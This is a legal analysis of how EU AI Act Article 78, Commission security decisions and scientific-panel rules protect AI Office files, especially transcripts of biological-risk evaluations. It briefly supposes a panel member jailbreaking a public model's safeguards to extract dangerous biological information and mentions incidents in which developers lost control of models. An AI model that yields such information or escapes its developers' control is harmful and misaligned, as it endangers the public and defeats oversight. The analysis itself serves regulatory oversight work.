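Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply Article 78 to information from model providers. The first covers everything obtained under Article 53, such as technical documentation, and the second covers everything obtained under Article 55, including serious-incident notices. Article 70(5) requires national authorities to follow Article 78 in all their work under the Act.

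Neither Article 53(7) nor Article 55(3) covers what the Commission obtains under Articles 91 and 92, or what companies send voluntarily under the Code. This gap is probably harmless, because Article 78 covers all information that authorities obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities". A Model Report should therefore get the same protection whether the company volunteered it or the Commission demanded it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) reads Article 53(7) as also protecting the documents that providers give to companies building on their models.

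The Digital Omnibus did not change Articles 53, 55 or 78. In the official EU text, the only change to Article 70 concerns guidance for companies.

### Paragraph 1: who is bound, and which interests count

The duty falls on the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the organisations that certify products) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". That last group is wide enough to include members of the scientific panel, Article 92 experts and contractors who run tests for the AI Office.

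Paragraph 1 requires all of them to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which leaves most of the practical rules to other laws. The Commission follows EU rules and each national authority follows its own country's, so two copies of the same transcript could be subject to quite different handling rules.

Paragraph 1 lists five interests to protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
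- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security interests
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings
- information classified under Union or national law

The words "in particular" introduce the list, so it is not exhaustive.

Only the protection for business information has an exception, which refers to Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Margoni and King give whistleblowing, workers' representation and disclosure in the public interest as examples of what the Directive allows. If a panel member leaked an evaluation to show that a provider had lied about biological risk, the exception might defeat a trade secrets complaint, but it would not excuse releasing transcripts that endangered public security. For that, the panel member would have to rely on the EU's whistleblower directive, which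 Article 87 applies to reports of breaches of the Act.

### Hazardous biology that no state has classified

Most pathogen-relevant findings come from private companies, and no government has classified them. The Act does not define "public and national security interests", so whether the phrase covers such findings is debatable.

The entry on security in paragraph 1 seems to cover unclassified information too. Classified information has its own entry in the list, so the entry on security would add little if it covered only classified information. Recital 167, which explains the purpose of the duty, also mentions the two separately. A transcript that could help someone attack the public with a pathogen seems a clear case of information that affects public security.

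The first of two main arguments against this reading is that the Act elsewhere distinguishes security from health. Its definition of systemic risk lists public health, safety and public security separately, as *High-risk AI transparency* (Söderlund, 2025) notes in passing, whereas Article 78 mentions only security. That wording might exclude a finding that a model gives laboratory workers poor safety advice, which is mainly a matter of health. But publishing that finding would probably do more good than harm. The argument is much weaker for information that would help with a deliberate attack.

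The other argument is that Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states, so the Commission might hesitate to decide for itself what threatens a country's national security. It could avoid the problem by relying on public security instead, unless a court treated "public and national security" as a single concept.

Article 78 is better read as covering information about hazardous biology even when it is not classified. This has limited practical effect, because the same general duty applies to all five interests and a finding that affects security gets no stricter storage or access rules. The security interest matters most when a provider has no trade secret to protect or has agreed to publication.

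The first of those situations could be common, since a transcript of a dangerous answer may have no commercial value. The law also protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Margoni and King argue that only a limited part of the information about AI systems is likely to qualify, partly because courts tend to reject vague claims. An official who considered only trade secrets could see no reason to withhold such a transcript.

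### Paragraph 2: request little, secure it, delete it

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary". They must protect what they obtain with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

The wording of paragraph 2 fits general-purpose models badly because it refers to "the risk posed by AI systems" and does not mention these models, which the Act regulates separately. Authorities must need the data both to assess that risk and to use their powers under the Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation.

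The most sensible reading of paragraph 2 is that requests about models fall under the exercise of powers and must be strictly necessary for that purpose. The AI Office would then need a reason to ask for a thousand transcripts if fifty would answer its question. If every request instead had to serve the assessment of an AI system, the Commission could hardly ask about models, which would contradict Article 91. If paragraph 2 did not apply to models, the Commission would not have to show strict necessity when it requested biological data. It would only have to meet Article 91's looser test that additional information be necessary for assessing compliance.

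The duties to secure and delete data are clearer. They apply to any data the authorities have obtained and do not mention AI systems, so they also cover model documentation.

The necessity test applies only to requests. Signatories to the Code send Model Reports, which include random samples of inputs and outputs, without being asked, so no official has to decide beforehand whether the Office needs the biological transcripts in those samples. The test applies when the Office asks for a larger sample.

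Paragraph 2 also applies only to authorities, whereas paragraph 1 applies to individuals as well. Paragraph 1 therefore requires an outside expert with a transcript on a laptop to keep the transcript confidential, but paragraph 2 doesn't directly require the expert to encrypt the laptop or delete the file afterwards. The Commission would have to impose those duties through a contract or its own rules.

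Article 78 sets no fixed period for deletion. The AI Office could reasonably keep an old Model Report to compare it with the next version, or keep evidence until a dispute over a fine has ended. Deletion must also comply with other Union or national law, so rules on public archives could apply. Long retention is a particular problem for records of a dangerous method, because the method may be just as useful to an attacker ten years later.

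### Paragraph 3: consultation and security clearance

Paragraph 3 requires prior consultation before some confidential information can be disclosed, but only if all of these conditions are met:

- A national authority exchanged the information in confidence with another national authority or the Commission.
- The case involves high-risk AI systems for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration, asylum and border control.
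- Law enforcement, border control, immigration or asylum authorities use those systems.
- Disclosure would jeopardise public and national security interests.

The authority considering disclosure must then consult the national authority that supplied the information and the deployer (the body using the system). Both have a right to give their views, but neither can veto the disclosure.

A biological finding about an ordinary chatbot would not meet these conditions, even if disclosing it would be dangerous. A national health agency that sent such a finding to the Commission would have no right to be consulted under paragraph 3.

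Providers have no such right either. Competition law gives companies more protection. In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-36/92 P* (1994), a Dutch electricity company objected that the Commission might pass one of its contracts to national authorities. The Court held that a company claiming business secrets must be able to give its views and go to court before the Commission hands the document to those authorities. If the same principle applied to the AI Act, a provider could object before the AI Office sent its Model Report to a national authority. But the principle protects business secrets, so it would not necessarily help a provider whose only concern was that the report was dangerous.

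Paragraph 3 also contains the article's only requirement for security clearance. When a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of one of these high-risk systems, the technical documentation must stay on the authority's premises. Only market surveillance staff with the appropriate clearance may see it or any copy. Article 78 has no equivalent rule for test records about dangerous pathogens.

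### Paragraphs 4 and 5: warnings and foreign regulators

Under paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs do not affect the rights and duties of the Commission, member states, their authorities and notified bodies to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. They also do not release anyone from a duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. For example, a provider could not rely on Article 78 to withhold a conversation log that a prosecutor had lawfully demanded.

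Paragraph 4 preserves existing powers without creating new ones, so an authority that wants to warn the public about a model needs a legal basis elsewhere. The paragraph does not list individual experts, so a panel member who found something alarming could not use it to issue a personal warning.

Paragraph 4 also sets no limit on how much detail a warning may contain. In most cases, the verdict would be enough to tell hospitals or other regulators that a model posed a biological risk, but a careless official might also attach the task description or a sample transcript.

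Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The sender and the foreign regulator must also have an arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

The authorities do not need the provider's consent and do not have to tell the provider. Each member state may make its own arrangements, and paragraph 5 does not specify who decides whether the protection abroad is adequate. The paragraph limits the recipients to "regulatory authorities", which seems to exclude a foreign testing institute without regulatory powers.

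### Professional secrecy and the consequences of a breach

EU officials already had a duty of confidentiality before the AI Act. *Article 339* (2016) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy. The duty applies to members of the EU institutions, members of committees, and officials and other staff. It continues after they leave their posts, so an official who moves from the AI Office to a company may not share the contents of a competitor's Model Report with that company.

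Article 339 gives only commercial examples: information about companies, their business relations and their costs. Like Article 78, it introduces its examples with the words "in particular". The European Court of Justice relied on those words in *Adams v Commission* (1985) to hold that the principle of professional secrecy is general and also covers information supplied by private individuals. The same reasoning could extend the principle to hazardous information.

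*Adams* also shows what can follow a breach. Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had given the Commission evidence of its anticompetitive practices. The Commission passed on documents that allowed the company to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. *The price of whistle blowing* (2012) describes his claim as one of the first damages suits against the Commission. The Court ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he was partly at fault.

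Claims of this kind now fall under Article 340 of the same treaty. A claimant must show actual damage caused by a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives individuals rights. A provider whose trade secrets leaked could at least try to prove lost sales. Victims of a biological attack would have to prove that the attacker used the leaked document and that the rule protecting public security gave them rights as individuals. They would probably fail to prove at least one of these.

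Discipline is the more direct sanction for an EU official. In *Bernard Connolly v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's dismissal of an official who had published, without permission, a book criticising EU monetary policy. The case was about free expression and loyalty rather than a leak, but it shows that discipline can extend to dismissal. That sanction does not threaten former officials or outside experts, who have no Commission job to lose.

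Article 339 does not mention national officials. The consequences for an official who leaks information depend on their own country's disciplinary and criminal law, so the same leak could lead to different penalties in different member states. The AI Act does not harmonise these penalties. Article 99 requires member states to punish breaches by "operators", such as providers and deployers, but does not require a fine for an authority or expert that leaks a document.

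All of these sanctions also depend on someone tracing the leak, which would be harder if several authorities held identical copies.

### What the article lacks

Article 78 forbids improper disclosure but contains few rules on how to prevent it. In particular, it lacks:

- **a need-to-know rule**, which would limit access within an authority to people who need the information for their work
- **a limit on use**, which would stop an authority from using the information for purposes unrelated to the Act
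- **markings**, which would tell a reader how sensitive a document is and how to store or send it
- **a category for hazardous information**, with stricter rules for a test record than for a verdict
- **a duty to report leaks** to the provider or to other authorities that hold the same material

Other EU laws show that some of these rules would be easy to write. *Article 8* of a 2008 regulation on checks of EU farm spending allows officials to share information only with people whose duties require them to know it. The rules on company mergers, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Professional secrecy*, limit the use of information to the request, investigation or hearing for which the authorities obtained it, and expressly cover national officials.

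The Digital Omnibus added Article 75a(8) to the AI Act, which says that information the AI Office collects through its new powers over AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the Act. The legislators did not add the same limit to Article 78 or to the Commission's powers over models. The deletion rule in Article 78(2) refers to the purpose for which an authority obtained the data, but it does not expressly forbid other uses before the data is deleted.

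For biological findings, the lack of a duty to report leaks may matter as much as the lack of a need-to-know rule. A provider cannot fix a weakness that leaked prompts expose until it knows about the leak. Other rules, such as the Commission's internal security rules and classification levels, may fill some of these gaps.

### The Oxford critique

Some lawyers have the opposite concern, that Article 78 protects companies too well. The Maltese lawyer Gauci argued in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, that trade secrecy could undermine the Act's transparency rules. He wrote that regulators must show that their requests are strictly necessary, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming confidentiality. Authorities might have to go to court before seeing the evidence, and the Act has no procedure for settling such disputes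 quickly.

Gauci relied on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a Court of Justice judgment of February 2025. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person concerned, citing trade secrets. The Court held that the company could not decide this alone and that an authority or court must weigh secrecy against the right of access in each case. Gauci thought this ruling contradicted Article 78.

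Article 78 governs what authorities do with information once they have it, and does not give providers a right to refuse a regulator's request. Margoni and King call this confidentiality "reactive", meaning that it restricts further disclosure by the authorities but does not cancel the provider's original duty to disclose. Söderlund similarly argues that the Act requires providers to hand over what authorities need to assess compliance, whatever legal protection the providers invoke. She notes that the Trade Secrets Directive leaves room for laws that require disclosure to public authorities in the public interest.

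On this reading, *Dun & Bradstreet* fits Article 78 quite well, because an authority can only weigh a secrecy claim if it is allowed to see the secret. Gauci also quoted Article 78 as providing that confidentiality must not "prevent or hinder effective enforcement". The enacted text, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not contain those words, although it does list the Act's effective implementation among the interests to protect.

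Gauci was writing a year before the Commission could enforce the rules for models, so he could not point to a provider that had successfully resisted the Commission. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses a formal request for information has risked a fine. It could still delay the process by disputing whether the data was strictly necessary. Gauci is right that Article 78 sets no deadline for resolving such a dispute.

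His criticism is stronger on what the public can learn. Margoni and King, who wrote mainly about the public summaries of training data, also worried that providers would label too much as confidential. They want providers to justify each claim, and an authority to decide on it and give reasons that a court can review. Gauci proposed giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim. If they failed, the regulator would automatically get access in a secure environment.

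These proposals address whether a company's commercial secrecy is justified, not whether the information is dangerous. An authority that rejected a trade-secret claim over a biological transcript would still have to consider public security before publishing it. Gauci's proposal for secure facilities could protect both commercial secrets and public security. He wanted designated experts to examine sensitive systems on site, under strict confidentiality, so that companies would have less reason to resist inspection. The same arrangement would let experts read biological test records without taking copies away.

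## How the Commission marks, sends and stores sensitive documents

The Commission's internal security rules contain a need-to-know rule and markings, both of which Article 78 lacks. The rules are based on two decisions of 13 March 2015. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443* covers security in general and creates a category called sensitive non-classified information. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* covers EU classified information, which has four levels.

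Both decisions apply to officials, seconded national experts, trainees, service providers and anyone else with access to information that the Commission handles. They therefore also cover outside experts who read the AI Office's files.

### Sensitive non-classified information

Information belongs in this category if the Commission must protect it, either because the Treaties or laws based on them require it or because the information is sensitive. The decision's examples include personal data and information covered by professional secrecy, so the category can include both an official's payslip and a report on a model's biological capabilities.

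Only people with a need to know may receive the information, but they do not need security clearance. Security staff may run background checks on anyone the decision covers, but no check is required before an official opens a file.

Staff add a security marking and handling instructions only "when deemed necessary", so a sensitive document may be unmarked. A colleague who received an unmarked transcript would have to recognise from its contents that it needed protection.

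Decision 2015/443 leaves most storage details to the handling instructions. Other EU bodies use the marking SENSITIVE for the same category, and their instructions give an idea of the usual standard. The European Labour Authority (ELA, 2024) requires the marking on every such document and limits access to people who need to know. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO, 2025) tells staff not to read sensitive documents in public places, to keep electronic copies on platforms that only the intended readers can open, and to lock paper copies away "where possible". These precautions are reasonable for a personnel file but weak for a transcript that could help someone work with a dangerous pathogen. The Commission's instructions may be stricter.

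A separate decision on computer systems, from the European Commission (2017), replaced the 2006 rules that Decision 2015/443 still cites.

A single regulation for every EU institution, which the Commission proposed in 2022, may eventually replace all these rules. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* shows three levels of non-classified information in the proposal: public use, normal and sensitive. None of them is specific to hazardous information. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the section on classified information in computer systems was still a draft in June 2026.

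### The four classified levels

EU classified information is information whose disclosure could harm the interests of the EU or a member state. Its classification level depends on how serious the harm could be. Two later decisions add detailed rules. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1962* (European Commission, 2019) covers the lowest level, and *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2019/1961* (European Commission, 2019) covers the two above it.

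| Level | Possible effect of disclosure | Clearance | Storage | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED | Disadvantage to EU or national interests | No | Locked office furniture | Accredited systems; internal post in a plain envelope; no ordinary email |
| CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL | Harm to essential interests | Yes | Security container or strong room in a secured area | Accredited systems; otherwise by hand or approved courier; no email or internal post |
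| SECRET UE/EU SECRET | Serious harm to essential interests | Yes | As for CONFIDENTIEL | As for CONFIDENTIEL, but no post or commercial courier to another member state |
| TRES SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave prejudice to essential interests | Yes | Specially accredited secured area with guards or an alarm system | Approved encryption; designated registries control distribution |

An accredited system is one the Commission's security authority has approved for information at a given level. At every level, readers must have a need to know.

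To clear an official, their country's security authority investigates whether they are loyal, trustworthy and reliable. The Commission's security authority may then grant them access to classified information for up to five years. In exceptional circumstances, it can grant temporary access before the full investigation ends. This access lasts up to six months and excludes TOP SECRET information.

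A registry must also log the recipients of each document classified CONFIDENTIEL or higher, the number of copies, and how and when staff eventually destroy it. If the Commission distributes several copies of a SECRET document, every page must show the copy number. The registry's log would give an investigator tracing a leaked transcript a list of people to start with, but the rules on sensitive non-classified information don't guarantee such a list.

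### Where a biological annex falls on arrival

A provider might send the AI Office a Model Report with an annex of biological test transcripts. The annex would almost certainly be sensitive non-classified information on arrival, because professional secrecy covers it and Article 78 requires the Commission to protect it. A "strictly confidential" stamp from the provider may alert the reader but does not give the annex an EU classification.

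When a member state supplies a document with a national classification, the Commission must protect it at the equivalent EU level. The same applies to classified information that a non-EU country supplies under a security agreement. A transcript that a government laboratory produced and classified could therefore be kept in a strong room, while a transcript with much the same content from a company could be kept in an access-restricted folder.

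### Can the Commission classify a company's document?

A provider cannot classify its own report under EU rules. Only an "originator" can do that, and Decision 2015/444 limits the role to EU institutions and bodies, member states, other countries and international organisations.

The Commission could probably act as originator for a document that a provider wrote. The definition of originator covers the body under whose authority classified information was created "and/or introduced into the Union's structures". Under Decision 2019/1961, the drafter and the originator need not be the same. On this reading, the Commission could classify the biological annex when adding it to its files.

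Private authorship can't in itself prevent the Commission from classifying a provider's annex, because the rules on classified contracts expect companies to create classified information while working for the Commission. There is still a reasonable argument against it, since the rules tell staff to consider classification when drafting a document and to classify information as soon as they produce it, whereas an annex might be months old when it reaches the Commission. If the Commission's lawyers were doubtful, the AI Office could copy the important passages into its own assessment and classify that. The original annex would then stay outside the classified system, which would defeat much of the purpose.

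The criteria for classification suit biological findings fairly well. A document must be at least RESTRICTED if its disclosure could facilitate crime, at least CONFIDENTIAL if it could facilitate serious crime, and at least SECRET if it could "threaten life directly". A finding that a model stayed below a threshold would probably meet none of these criteria. A description of the tasks on which a model gives useful help might justify RESTRICTED. Transcripts containing real help with a dangerous agent should be at least CONFIDENTIAL. Whether they should be SECRET depends on how "directly" is interpreted, since an attacker would still have to act on them.

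Another criterion in Decision 2019/1962 requires classification as at least RESTRICTED if disclosure could breach a promise to keep a third party's information confidential. Classification also depends on harm to the interests of the EU or a member state, which presumably excludes most ordinary trade secrets. Without that condition, the criterion, read literally, would cover nearly everything that providers send in confidence and leave little in the non-classified category.

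Under both 2019 decisions, the staff member drafting a document considers whether it needs classification and consults the head of unit or director if in doubt. The Commission, as originator, decides. The criteria do not require a biologist's advice, and the provider has no right to request classification or object to it.

The AI Office could make the level a document gets depend less on individual officials by setting standard levels. Originators may set a standard level for categories of information that they regularly create, provided that each document still gets the right level. This covers the Office's own assessments more clearly than providers' annexes, which the Office doesn't write itself, so it could at least adopt a standard level for its assessments of biological risk.

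It could also classify parts of a document separately. A Model Report could have a low level or none for its verdicts, with the transcripts in a detachable CONFIDENTIAL annex. The whole document must be classified at least as high as its most sensitive part, so quoting one transcript in a summary would raise the summary's level, and far fewer people could read it. A compilation may need a higher level than any of its sources. An AI Office comparison of how well ten models perform the same biological tasks could well need one, because it would show an attacker which model to choose for each task.

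### What would change for later readers

The table compares the default position with the two middle levels.

| Later reader | Sensitive non-classified | CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office official | Need to know | Need to know, clearance and a security briefing |
| National official | Need to know; national law governs the copy | Need to know, clearance and the originator's written consent |
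| Contractor in the EU | Need to know and any contract terms | Clearance for each reader, and for the premises if the firm keeps documents there; the originator's written consent |
| Foreign regulator | A confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5) | A security agreement or similar arrangement; the originator's written consent |

A reader may not pass the document on without the originator's consent. The originator must also agree before anyone uses the document for a new purpose, a limit that Article 78 does not expressly set. But if the Commission is the originator, it would be consenting to its own use, so the rule would constrain other recipients more than the Commission.

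The RESTRICTED level is a compromise that requires no security clearance, so the AI Office could give a new specialist access without waiting for a national investigation. The specialist would still have to acknowledge responsibility for protecting the information, work on an accredited system and keep paper copies locked away.

If a document were classified, staff would also have to report any suspected breach to the Commission's security authority at once, and the Commission would have to take appropriate steps to inform the originator if the document had been compromised. If the Commission had classified an annex, the Commission itself would be the originator, so the provider would have no right under these rules to be told about the leak.

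Higher levels would slow the AI Office down. Officials could not email transcripts to each other or read them on personal devices, and accredited systems may lack the tools evaluators use to analyse a large set of model outputs. Discussing the Office's conclusions with the provider would also be harder. The rules on consent mention parties in the EU, foreign states, international organisations and contractors abroad, but not foreign companies without a Commission contract, which would include most leading American providers.

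Classification would also protect only the copies in the Commission's system. The original would stay on the provider's computers, under whatever security the provider had chosen.

### Sending documents under Article 14

Since August 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has governed how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts proceedings that may lead to fines. Under Article 14, documents sent to or from the Commission must be transmitted "by digital means" and bear at least one qualified electronic signature, which meets strict requirements in EU law.

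The signature shows who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since, but it does not encrypt the contents. Article 14 allows the Commission to issue technical specifications for transmission, which could require encryption, but the article itself does not require it.

A provider may use registered mail only if exceptional circumstances make digital transmission "impossible or exceedingly difficult". It may deliver documents by hand only if registered mail is also impossible or exceedingly difficult. A document's sensitivity is not a ground for either exception. A provider that wanted to bring its biological annex to Brussels on an encrypted drive would therefore have trouble relying on them, because dangerous contents do not make a file harder to upload.

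Article 14 also fits poorly with the rules on classified documents. Under those rules, electronic transmission is also preferred, but only over accredited systems, which most providers presumably lack. A provider could argue that this makes digital transmission impossible. Under Article 14, it would then have to turn to post before hand delivery, although the Commission's own staff may not post a SECRET document to another member state. The exceptions cover only documents sent to the Commission, so Article 14, read literally, requires the Commission to send even a SECRET document digitally to a provider without an accredited system.

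These problems may be rare for Model Reports, because the Regulation covers evaluations and fining proceedings rather than routine reporting under the Code of Practice. The AI Office may specify a secure channel for that reporting, but neither the Code nor Article 14 names a platform or sets a minimum standard of encryption. The security of a biological annex in transit therefore depends on what the Office specifies.

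### The AI Office's evaluation unit

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began. This figure excludes the Office's other units.

A unit of that size can protect confidentiality more easily because managers can know who is working on which model. Giving security clearance to everyone who handles biological transcripts would also be realistic, especially as only a few of the 36 are likely to specialise in biology.

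The unit's workload makes it harder to limit access to the findings. The upper end of the Code chairs' estimate is 15 providers. If each had one model that required a new report every six months, the unit would receive 30 reports a year, on top of incident notices and replies to formal requests. Officials who cannot keep up will need help from outside experts, who will also have access to the findings.

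### Breaches at the European Medicines Agency and the Commission

Hackers have already stolen files that companies gave to an EU regulator. On 9 December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU market, announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech said the same day that the attackers had accessed documents from their COVID-19 vaccine application, which were stored on one of the agency's servers. They added that their own systems had not been breached.

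In January 2021 the agency reported that some of the stolen documents had appeared online. The attackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way the agency said could undermine trust in vaccines.

The theft is the closest precedent for a leak of Model Reports. The attackers obtained the companies' documents through the regulator, so the companies' defences could not have stopped them. A regulator is also an efficient target because it holds files from several competitors. As with the altered correspondence, someone who stole a Model Report could edit it before publishing it, to make a model look safer or more dangerous. An electronic signature on the original would help the Commission prove the change, but it would not undo the disclosure of genuine transcripts.

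At least three security incidents at the Commission became public in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reported an attack on 24 March on the Commission's account with Amazon's cloud service, months after another incident had potentially exposed some staff details. A spokesman said the March attack had not affected internal systems. According to SecurityWeek's *European Commission Reports Cyber Intrusion and Data Theft*, the affected cloud infrastructure hosted the Commission's public web presence, and a group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen more than 350 gigabytes. Keeping the web servers separate from the internal systems seems to have limited the damage, so it matters a good deal which system holds the AI Office's files.

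The attack that the Commission detected in October 2026 reached further into its systems. It disrupted the Commission for ten days and affected its personnel portal and medical reimbursement system, according to Politico reporting that Lyon (2026) recounted in *LIVE*. Daily Sabah's *European Commission hit by cyberattack* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the attackers might have compromised large amounts of personal data, while Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026) described the extent of the leak as unknown.

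*European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that investigators have since found one definite loss, the exposure of the names and email addresses of people registered with EU Academy. It also reports that the attackers used AI and that the Commission suspended access to the site. Hackers backed by China are suspected, according to *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (Euronews, 2026). If they were responsible, the AI Office has to protect its files from a state with a strong interest in American and European models as well as from criminals looking for data to sell.

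Neither the March nor the October attack is known to have reached the AI Office's files. The October attack still raises concern about the default category, sensitive non-classified information, because it covers both personal data and an unclassified biological annex. The annex may be on a better-protected system, but its category does not guarantee that.

Moving the annex to a classified system would make a similar theft much harder, though not impossible. In June 2026 the Council's document register listed a report on incidents and compromises involving EU classified information in 2025.

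## Access for the scientific panel and outside evaluators

Some people who read the AI Office's files or produce findings for it do not work for the Commission. The 60 members of the scientific panel advise the Office, independent experts can evaluate a model on its behalf, and contractors are developing its biological tests. The most detailed access rules apply to documents that the panel requests.

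### How the panel obtains a provider's documents

The panel cannot demand documents from a provider directly. It must go through the AI Office, using the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a member as rapporteur for a task, normally with two contributors. It considers their expertise and availability, and any conflicts of interest or security concerns.
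2. The rapporteur prepares a request. It must show that the rapporteur could not do the task without the information, and that the "amount, scope, granularity and type" requested do not exceed what the task needs.
3. At least a third of the panel's members, 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send the request.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. If the Office asks for more detail, the two weeks run from the rapporteur's answer. It must give reasons for a refusal.
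5. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a formal request under Article 91, which the Commission sends to the provider.
6. Before seeing the reply, the rapporteur must promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.
7. The rapporteur and contributors get access by secure means for a limited time. They can ask for an extension if they justify it.

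The rapporteur must justify the "granularity" of a request, meaning its level of detail. A rapporteur who wanted the transcripts of a biological evaluation would have to explain why the scores and a description of the tasks were not enough. When the AI Office assesses the request, however, the Regulation requires it to consider trade secrets and confidential business information, and does not mention danger to the public. A dangerous transcript with no commercial value might therefore pass the assessment more easily than a harmless description of the training data.

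The rapporteur's promise adds a limit on use that Article 78 lacks. Article 17 requires the promise only from the rapporteur, although under recital 12 all the "requesting members", including the contributors, should make it. The Regulation doesn't specify whether members may download copies. Since the rapporteur has to describe their safeguards, the drafters probably expected some documents to reach members' own computers, but they included no express duty to delete the documents when access ends. Members may not delegate their work, so they could not have a research assistant read transcripts.

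These safeguards cover only documents that the Commission obtains because the panel asked for them. They do not cover a Model Report already in the AI Office's files, or documents from a national authority that has asked the panel for help. If the Office wanted advice on a Model Report, it could decide how many panel members see the biological samples and for how long, subject to the Commission's general need-to-know rule.

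According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on topics including incidents in which developers lost control of models. The AI Office had been collecting information on such incidents from companies, and Articles 15 to 17 would not have prevented it from briefing all 60 panel members on what it had received.

### How much members need to see before voting on an alert

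A qualified alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members (31 of 60). According to Recital 10, the threshold is higher because of the possible consequences for the provider.

Suppose a rapporteur and two contributors have obtained a provider's biological test record and believe it justifies an alert. Even if all three vote in favour, they need 28 more votes from members who are not allowed to see the record, because Article 17 limits access to those three.

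The Regulation does not specify what the other members should see. They would presumably read the draft alert, which would have to contain the verdict and some description of the tasks. If the rapporteur quoted a transcript in the draft, all 60 members would see part of the test record, and the restriction in Article 17 would achieve little. A close paraphrase could have the same effect.

Most members probably don't need the transcripts to vote responsibly. A specialist in computing thresholds or fundamental rights could not judge whether a model's answer would work in a laboratory, so seeing the answer would add risk without improving the decision. The rapporteur could circulate the verdict with a general description of the tasks, and the contributors could confirm that the record supports the verdict. But the rest of the panel would find it hard to detect an error shared by those three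 people.

The AI Office must provide a secure interface through which the panel sends alerts and supporting evidence, but the Regulation does not require one for members' discussions beforehand. The panel's rules of procedure may impose this requirement, since they can add more specific procedures for alerts. They must also cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. It is doubtful whether silence could count towards the 31 votes, because Article 18 requires a decision by a majority of the members.

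Panel members can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, without documents from the provider. A member might bypass a public model's safeguards and obtain dangerous biological information. The prompts and answers would be as hazardous as a provider's test record, but Article 17 would not restrict which panel members could read them.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

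### Secrecy and publication

Article 13 forbids panel members to disclose confidential information they acquire through their work. They must also follow Article 339 of the EU treaty and the Commission's two security decisions, one on sensitive information and one on classified information. All 60 members have signed a declaration of confidentiality.

If a member breaks these rules, the Commission may take "all appropriate measures", including dismissal. Dismissal is a mild penalty because appointments last only two years and members are paid only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. For most members, damage to their reputation would probably be a stronger deterrent.

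Article 13 does not clearly cover what panel members learn elsewhere. A biosecurity researcher on the panel could publish a finding from their own laboratory, even if it closely resembled one in a confidential file. A wider rule would make it hard for active researchers to serve, but it may be difficult to tell afterwards whether a member drew on their own research or the file.

The Regulation bars members from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This restriction ends with their term, but their duty of professional secrecy continues.

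The panel must also work transparently. Under Article 12, its secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The article has no exception for public safety. Read literally, it could require the secretariat to publish an opinion that described hazardous biological tasks, if the opinion contained no business secrets.

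The secretariat could avoid that result by arguing that preventing a biological attack is a strategic interest of the Union. More convincingly, it could rely on Article 78 of the Act, which protects public security and which an implementing regulation cannot override. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also refers to the wider exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents, which include public security. But it repeats the narrower list for opinions and recommendations, and as a recruitment notice it cannot amend a regulation.

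The secretariat must also publish the conclusions of the panel's hearings with outside experts and companies, and Article 12 lists no exceptions to this duty. If the panel heard evidence about a biological evaluation, it would have to write the conclusions in general terms or rely on Article 78 to withhold the details. Article 12 does not mention qualified alerts, so the secretariat probably has no duty to publish them.

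### Biosecurity specialists on the panel

The Commission received more than 1,000 applications for the 60 places, according to *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office* (Michely, 2026). The Commission's call listed eight areas of expertise and required candidates to have at least one. The area on misuse covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, as well as manipulation, loss of control and discrimination. The call did not reserve places for biosecurity specialists.

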